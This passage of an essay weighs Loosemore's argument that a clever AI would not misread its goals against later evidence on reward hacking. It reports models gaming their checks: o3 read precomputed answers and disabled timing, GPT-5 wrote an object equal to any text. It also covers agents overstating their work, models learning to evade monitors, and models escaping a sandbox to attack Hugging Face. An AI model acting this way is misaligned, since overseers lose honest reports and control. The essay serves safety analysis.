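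A connected AI can go wrong without misunderstanding anything, though the defender is right that misunderstanding a word in only one place would be strange. The AI will have learned separate concepts of happiness, pleasure, looking happy, and saying that one is happy. Its builders have to connect its goal to the concept of happiness. If they connect it to pleasure by mistake, the AI can understand all four concepts perfectly and still put people on the dopamine drip.

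The comparison with the car also assumes that isolating the goals takes extra work. The commenter with the arithmetic example thought it would take less work, at least for an AI that already has a good model of the world. The easiest way to make such an AI act is to write the rule for choosing actions by hand, and people usually build the easiest thing first. Loosemore thought that a system like that would never become intelligent enough to matter.

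It is also unclear how far swarm relaxation avoids utility functions. In jessicat's view, one could take a network of weak constraints, add a unit representing the AI's own action, and add constraints that favour good outcomes. The network would then choose actions much as an expected utility maximiser does. However, it could also satisfy those constraints by predicting good outcomes that its action will not produce, a complication jessicat called "wishful thinking".

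Loosemore gave another commenter a rough picture of his own method. In an ordinary neural network, information flows from many detailed units, such as the points of an image, to a few abstract ones. He asked the commenter to imagine the reverse, where a few abstract units activate many detailed ones until a plan emerges, with as much context as possible shaping the plan along the way. This explains how context gets into the plan, but not what keeps the abstract units aimed at the right thing.

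### Sanity checks, vinegar and seven billion people

Loosemore often appealed to what AI developers do. For example, a program that has to answer quickly may cut a search short, so a wise programmer adds a check that the result is not obviously stupid. He reported that every AI programmer he knew agreed that a plan that grossly conflicted with its own goal was a sign of a fault. The developers at the 2014 symposium had told him that they would never use a utility function and a stack of goals in a real system. He knew four other people who were designing AGI, and three of them, Ben Goertzel, Peter Voss and Monica Anderson, completely accepted his argument.

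This is some evidence of what people in the field intended to build. It is weaker evidence that their checks would work, since none of them had a system clever enough to seriously test them. A later commenter asked Loosemore what a sanity check would examine. If it examines the AI's raw actions, it may find only a network connection and some encrypted files. If it examines the predicted results, it has to determine what kind of world the AI's internal data describe and whether that world is sane.

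The same commenter told a story in which someone suggests laying a very long plank across a river, and an engineer calculates that it will fall down. The newspapers report that scientists are warning of falling bridges. Someone else says that nobody would be stupid enough to build a bridge like that, and that the real one will have more supports. The engineer asks to see the drawings. The story sums up the whole dispute well, but it is a little unfair to Loosemore, who had at least said what kind of supports he wanted.

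Vaniver had experience in numerical optimisation, in which a person describes a problem mathematically and a computer finds the best solution. One of Vaniver's favourite stories was about George Dantzig, a founder of the field, who tried to compute an ideal diet for losing weight. The computer's recipe called for 500 gallons of vinegar. This perfectly solved the problem as Dantzig had written it down, and his wife Anne could laugh it off. Vaniver had spent many hours closing such gaps between a problem and its mathematical description, and so found it easy to imagine an AI with the same trouble.

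Loosemore could fairly say that Dantzig's program had no information about food beyond the numbers it was given, while a superintelligence would know a great deal. But the sanity check in the story was Anne, who had the common sense the program lacked and had to accept the plan before anything happened. Vaniver worried that computers increasingly act before anyone can check them, as in high-frequency trading and cars' emergency systems. Even where people do check, they come to trust a system that is usually right, and so become less likely to notice when it is wrong.

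Vaniver explained the danger by distinguishing cleverness, the ability to find a plan that achieves some result, from wisdom, the ability to work out what a plan will lead to and whether that is desirable. Vaniver compared them to the engines and the guidance system of an aircraft. If the engines improve but the guidance stays the same, a slight tremble at the controls may send the plane into a spin. Dantzig's program was clever without being wise, and so is much other useful software, which works because people have chosen the right problem for it.

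Loosemore was thinking of human beings, in whom intelligence and wisdom usually develop together. His best reply is that a system able to take over the world would need to understand people well. But understanding people is only half of wisdom as Vaniver defined it, and the other half is judging whether a result is desirable.

Humans are not an entirely reassuring example either. A commenter reminded Loosemore that some of the seven billion humans he counts as swarm relaxation intelligences would kill you because you inconvenienced them, or because it seemed fun. Even these people have brains extremely similar to everyone else's, and an AI would not. Vaniver added that damage to a small part of the brain can greatly change how a person behaves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that swarm relaxation systems have no single point of failure.

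Loosemore dealt with human wrongdoing elsewhere, in a point-by-point reply to a list of ten myths about AI risk. One of the supposed myths was that more intelligent AIs would be more moral, and the objection given in the list was that high intelligence doesn't guarantee morality in humans. Loosemore answered that we design an AI's motivation, so we don't have to wait and see how it turns out. If humans have a "psychopathic-selfish module", he argued, it would be "trivially easy" for an AI's designers to leave it out. He also complained that neither MIRI nor FHI had answered his 2014 paper, and said that MIRI had turned down an invitation to respond when he presented it.

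A designer can choose what to include, but the reply weakens Loosemore's argument. He had recommended swarm relaxation partly because it spreads motivation across the whole system. If selfishness sits in a removable module, human motivation is less spread out than he said. If it doesn't, removing it may be hard. And once the designers have changed the motivation, seven billion humans are no longer examples of the kind of system they are building.

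### Loosemore's case against reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. This seems to be another way an AI could end up with a simple goal, since it has a single number to increase. Sotala had relied on reinforcement learning in a series of posts about how an AI might learn human concepts. When he asked for Loosemore's opinion of the posts in the thread, Loosemore told him that reinforcement learning was "just a disaster".

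Loosemore did not dispute that something like reinforcement learning happens in small parts of the brain. But he thought neuroscientists had found it there too easily, because almost any circuit with some feedback and adaptation can be made to look like reinforcement learning. He also thought that finding it in low-level circuits would reveal little about how a mind works as a whole. Computers use only zeros and ones at the lowest level, but that doesn't mean they can only make statements about zeros and ones.

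Loosemore's main objection was to reinforcement learning as the central mechanism of an intelligent system. Before such a system can connect a situation with an action and a reward, other machinery has to pick out what matters in the situation and suggest actions worth trying. He thought it absurd to put the small reward loop at the centre when this supporting machinery produces nearly all of the system's intelligence. He believed that behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by rewards and punishments, had died out for this reason. When psychologists began to study the supporting machinery, they created modern cognitive psychology.

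Sotala agreed that reinforcement learning was not enough by itself, but disputed the idea that it was only a loose description of behaviour. His counterexample was DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which he considered possibly the most general-purpose AI yet built, and whose designers had explicitly made reinforcement learning part of its mechanism. He admitted that this was only moderate evidence, since SHRDLU, a celebrated early language program, had also been the most advanced system of its time and its mechanisms had turned out to be useless. Loosemore disagreed emphatically, though with good humour.

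Loosemore returned to the subject in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, an essay that opens with a complaint about people who ask for donations to fight "nonexistent threats from AI". He used "global" to mean reinforcement learning that controls the whole system. In the discussion that followed, he argued that this would need staggering amounts of computation and experience for anything more complicated than a reflex or an insect. In his view, research on how such a system might misbehave was therefore worthless, and donations to fund it were wasted. A commenter replied that the case for AI risk did not depend on any one design, and that a safety method developed for one kind of motivation would probably suggest methods for others. Loosemore did not see how anything could carry over from a mechanism that he believed could never be built at full scale.

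Loosemore's point about the supporting machinery is good, but it does not show that the reward is unimportant. A reward could account for very little of an AI's thinking and still determine the goals that thinking serves. This matters more now that developers routinely use reinforcement learning on models that have already learned a great deal from text, since those models have much of the machinery he said was missing.

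Loosemore never gave his readers in the thread a full alternative to the design he was attacking. He told one of them that he was keeping most of it "under wraps" because the mechanisms that made the AI safer would also make it very powerful. A 2010 paper he had written with Trevor Harley and the connectionist work of the 1980s contained hints of it. After a long exchange with Vaniver, Loosemore decided that the subject needed a book and suggested pausing the discussion until he had written a "seriously detailed technical" one. Vaniver approved and advised him to examine at length whether a machine could be good at pursuing goals but only partly good at understanding them.

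## What trained AI systems have shown since

Loosemore disclosed little of his design, but within ten years of his paper other developers had built AI systems that write software, hold conversations and follow instructions in plain English. Most are large language models. Developers train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. These systems are capable enough that some of each side's predictions can be tested on them.

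### A machine neither side described

A language model resembles swarm relaxation more than it resembles a Canonical Logical AI. Nobody writes in its concepts. Its concept of happiness is a set of patterns across many adjustable numbers, most of which also help with other concepts, and each word it produces results from a huge number of small influences. It has no line of code for "maximise happiness" and no hand-written utility function. Loosemore was right to favour the connectionist tradition over symbols and fixed rules.

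Language models resemble swarm relaxation systems only in part. The units in swarm relaxation keep adjusting to one another until they settle, while a language model typically passes information through its layers in one direction to produce each word. Developers also shape a language model's behaviour with reinforcement learning, which Loosemore had called a disaster.

Neural networks have also produced something like the "Gotcha cases" that Loosemore told jessicat would not arise. The standard example is an image classifier that gets a picture wrong after someone alters it in a way that wouldn't fool a person. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions this weakness in an essay on how human-like an AI's motives need to be, but he adds that image classifiers can still be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. Jessicat was right that diffuse concepts can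 fail in surprising places. Whether such failures are disastrous depends on what the system is doing and whether anyone, including the system itself, is searching for them.

### What o3 said about its own cheating

A system reward hacks when it scores well on a test or training measure without doing what the people who chose the measure wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey for MIRI, describes an early example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which the boat sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of completing the race.

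Loosemore could dismiss the boat as easily as Dantzig's vinegar. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, pointed out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the program could not have known it was cheating, because it did not know what a race was. METR's newer examples are harder to dismiss. In one, METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The test compared the program's output with a correct answer that the scorer had already computed. o3 wrote code that searched the running test for that answer and returned it. The code also disabled part of the timing mechanism, so the program seemed to run almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

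This is the closest a real system has come to the Nanny that Furcas described. o3 had produced its plan even though it could state what the user wanted and that the plan did not fit.

Telling o3 not to hack made little difference. On another task, METR ran each version of the instructions 20 times and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to hack. It did so in 80 per cent of runs with the original instructions, 80 per cent with "Please do not cheat" added, 95 per cent when asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, and 70 per cent when given a story about helping Alzheimer's researchers. With so few runs, the differences between these figures mean little, but all of them are high. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* reports similar results. In its tests, o3 hacked far more than four other models, often after being told not to.

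METR's human testers could earn more by scoring higher, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. A few had cheated in more ordinary ways, such as starting the clock late. This is fairly good support for Loosemore's appeal to seven billion human examples.

o3's ten answers are limited evidence. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted. METR also asked the question after the hacks, and o3 may not have made the same judgment while planning them. OpenAI shared some of o3's private reasoning with METR, and in the cases METR's classifier had flagged, o3 reasoned about the hack in much the same terms as in its visible output. The hacks were therefore not accidental, but o3 may have thought of the test as a game in which unconventional solutions were fair, a possibility METR raises.

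The behaviour also varied by task. o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs across one large set of METR's tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. METR suspects the difference was partly because the model could see the entire scoring function in the second set.

The American standards agency NIST (2025) notes that judging whether a test is valid requires knowing only whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, not what the model intended. Most figures on reward hacking count only such violations, but an argument about the Nanny depends on what the model understood when it committed them.

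### Impossible tests and the option to ask

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed much of the doubt about what the user wanted. They changed the automated tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. If a description implied that a function should return 2, for example, a test might require 3. They told the models to put the description first, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model could pass only by cheating.

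OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one set built from real software projects. It passed 54 per cent in a second version of that set, where the tests also contradicted each other. In one case it wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two incompatible tests would both pass. On a set of self-contained programming puzzles, it cheated only 2.9 per cent of the time.

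Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the puzzles. In a version with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent under the strictest ones. This suggests that much of the cheating under loose instructions came from misreading what the user cared about, and a model that misreads vague requests but respects clear ones is not much like the Nanny. On the larger software tasks, however, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66 to 54 per cent. Some of the remaining cheating may still be due to confusion. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, once defended a wrong solution as preserving "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

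The same experiments included a small test of Loosemore's favourite remedy, having the AI consult people. When the models could flag a faulty task for a human and stop, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory software tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. That is a large improvement from a simple measure, and Loosemore deserves some credit for insisting on it. The option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less, and it depended on the model deciding to use it, which is the weakness jessicat had found in Loosemore's procedure.

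Checking code that does not depend on the model's cooperation has had mixed results too. Zhong and colleagues had other language models read records of the cheating. These monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger tasks, and one accepted the backward compatibility excuse.

METR warns that penalizing a model during training each time such a monitor catches a hack also rewards hacks the monitor misses. It points to experiments in which models under strong pressure of this kind learned to get around the monitor. Jessicat's objection to a search for approval also applies to this kind of training. METR would rather have developers use the monitor to find loopholes and then close them.

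### What reinforcement learning adds

Loosemore could reply to all this that the models misbehaved after developers used reinforcement learning to control their behaviour, which he had told them not to do.

There is good evidence for part of this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, using eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming. In one, a customer service agent could improve its ratings by sending the rating link less often to angry customers. In another, an email assistant could advise its user to ignore a message recommending a better email assistant.

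The later model in each pair gamed its instructions more often, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others. Some of the increase reflects ability, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to cheat. *Steering RL Training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a more direct demonstration. In its experiment, a small loophole let a Qwen model overwrite the function grading its code. The model learned to do so in every observed training run, within about 100 steps, and afterwards hacked in 79 per cent of evaluations.

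These results count against Loosemore's claim that we can learn nothing from research on reinforcement learning because no such system could work at full scale. Reinforcement learning changed how these networks used the understanding they already had.

Reinforcement learning is only part of the cause, since the models in these pairs already gamed their instructions to some extent before it. Rogero describes a medical system that was trained to detect pneumonia from labelled scans, without reinforcement learning. It learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Any training that uses a measurable stand-in for what people want can go wrong this way.

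Loosemore also expected a clever system to notice a bad plan if it thought about it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested something close to this by varying how much each model reasoned before acting. All six models gamed their instructions more at high effort than at low effort, although in three cases the difference was small enough that it could be chance. The two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning at all, which gives his view some support. A little reasoning may therefore help, but there is no sign that more of it eliminates the problem.

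LessWrong users disagree about what models learn from reinforcement learning. In a discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant described miscellaneous habits that had helped in training but no longer fitted the situation. Another thought the evidence increasingly favoured a real tendency to seek reward. The first explanation would put current models closer to Loosemore's picture of many weak influences with no master goal, though they still cheat. The second would mean that something like a terminal goal can develop in a network whose builders never wrote one.

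### The cheating of 2026

Newer models still have the problem. Rogero collects cases from 2026, and although MIRI has an obvious interest in the subject, most of the findings come from other organisations. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its main set of software tasks. The research group Transluce examined records of real-world use of coding agents and classed nearly 2 per cent of the records as involving severe misbehaviour, such as flagrantly overstating what the agent had achieved.

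It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more often. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. On the SpecBench benchmark, more capable models hacked less. The cheating itself fits poorly with Loosemore's prediction that a system which overrode its makers' obvious intentions would blunder everywhere, because these models are excellent programmers and some of their hacks are technically impressive.

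He also predicted that such a system would fail long before it became dangerous. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks, or to appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* interprets this as an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. It adds that OpenAI has not released the information that would show whether the model "knew" it was doing wrong. The attack is therefore strong evidence that a system can competently cause harm by doing something nobody wanted, but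 weaker evidence about what the system understood.

### Requests that models get right

The best evidence for Loosemore is that language models usually do something sensible with the vague requests people give them every day. In Sotala's version of the argument, an AI would have to learn to use context on simple requests before anyone trusted it with difficult ones. Language models did learn to use context this way, well before they could do anything like take over the world.

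In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI should take more notice of GPT-4, which generally did what he meant and not what he literally said. He recalled two stories from MIRI researchers. In Yudkowsky's, a genie asked to get your mother out of a building throws her out of it. Nate Soares had used the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which floods the room when Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. Barnett did not expect AIs in the near future to fail dramatically at anything like the cauldron task.

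Barnett claimed that MIRI had expected trouble with two separate tasks: producing an explicit function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and making an AI care about that function. He thought the first had nearly been achieved, because anyone could now ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. He was careful not to accuse MIRI of believing that AI would never understand human values.

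Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what humans would approve of. He had always worried about getting an idea into an AI's preferences, which he said was different from getting it into its predictions. Another critic of Barnett's argument remarked that telling an AI to "dial a random phone number" and ask what's good is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. A defender answered that a language model is more like a person as clever as you are, plugged directly into your brain.

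A participant on MIRI's side argued that getting an AI to care about what people want should be harder than getting it to understand what they want, because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. An AI that is wrong about chemistry does chemistry badly, and training corrects it, but an AI with the wrong preferences need not be worse at anything. An opponent objected that developers decide what training punishes, so they can make it punish bad preferences too. Reward hacking supports both of them to a degree. Training does shape what models do, as the opponent said, but towards whatever scores well, and developers can punish only what they notice.

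MIRI's side conceded a point when one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, whom Barnett quotes, admitted that the two of them had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. This matters for the older dispute because developers can now start from a system that already has the concept they want and try to direct its motives toward that concept. Yudkowsky thought the gain was small. He considered the rise of deep learning a serious setback overall because it is hard to see what such a network is doing. Loosemore had hoped that spreading motivation across a whole system would make it stable, but doing so also makes the motivation hard to inspect.

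Carlsmith takes a position between them. He agrees that a system can know what honesty is without being motivated by it. But he thinks that learning human concepts so early makes those concepts more likely to shape a model's motives, and he is impressed by how well good behaviour carries over to new situations. He complains that people who count each bad incident as evidence that alignment is hard seldom count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. His complaint is fair, and it applies to the studies of reward hacking, most of which were designed to find bad behaviour. He still suspects that the models' underlying motives are quite strange.

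### TAG's defence of Loosemore

Loosemore's argument came up again on LessWrong in *Is LessWrong dead without Cox's theorem*, a discussion that began with a question about the foundations of probability and turned into a dispute over whether the site mistreats its critics. A user called TAG offered Loosemore as an example, quoting a 2013 warning in which Yudkowsky called him "a known permanent idiot". TAG's opponent replied that other users had heavily downvoted the warning and had kept talking to Loosemore.

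They then argued about whether Loosemore had been right. TAG took his point to be that an AI would not use one set of meanings to interpret commands and another to deal with the world. TAG thought Yudkowsky's fears made sense only for an AI with its goals in a separate module that it could not correct, and that few real designs had such a module.

The opponent thought the danger could arise without a separate module. Someone might ask an obedient AI for as many paperclips as possible on a desk within three hours. Loosemore would say that an AI able to understand English would know not to take this literally. The opponent called that "a reasonable hope", but pointed out that some people are bad at reading context and very good at getting things done. Even if 99 per cent of workable designs were safe for Loosemore's reasons, the remaining 1 per cent would justify the worry, and Loosemore had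 claimed that the scenario was incoherent.

Nobody seems to have compared Loosemore's paper with the evidence on reward hacking. Language models now come close to meeting TAG's condition, since the network that interprets the request also writes the code and has no separate module of hand-written goals. This seems to prevent the crude misunderstandings in the old stories. However, o3 still planned to do something other than what a user wanted, even though it correctly described what the user wanted afterwards.

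TAG also argued that an AI is not much of a threat if it obeys verbal commands, because people can tell it to stop. This assumes the AI will obey even when a command gets in the way of its task. o3 mostly did not obey when METR asked it not to cheat.
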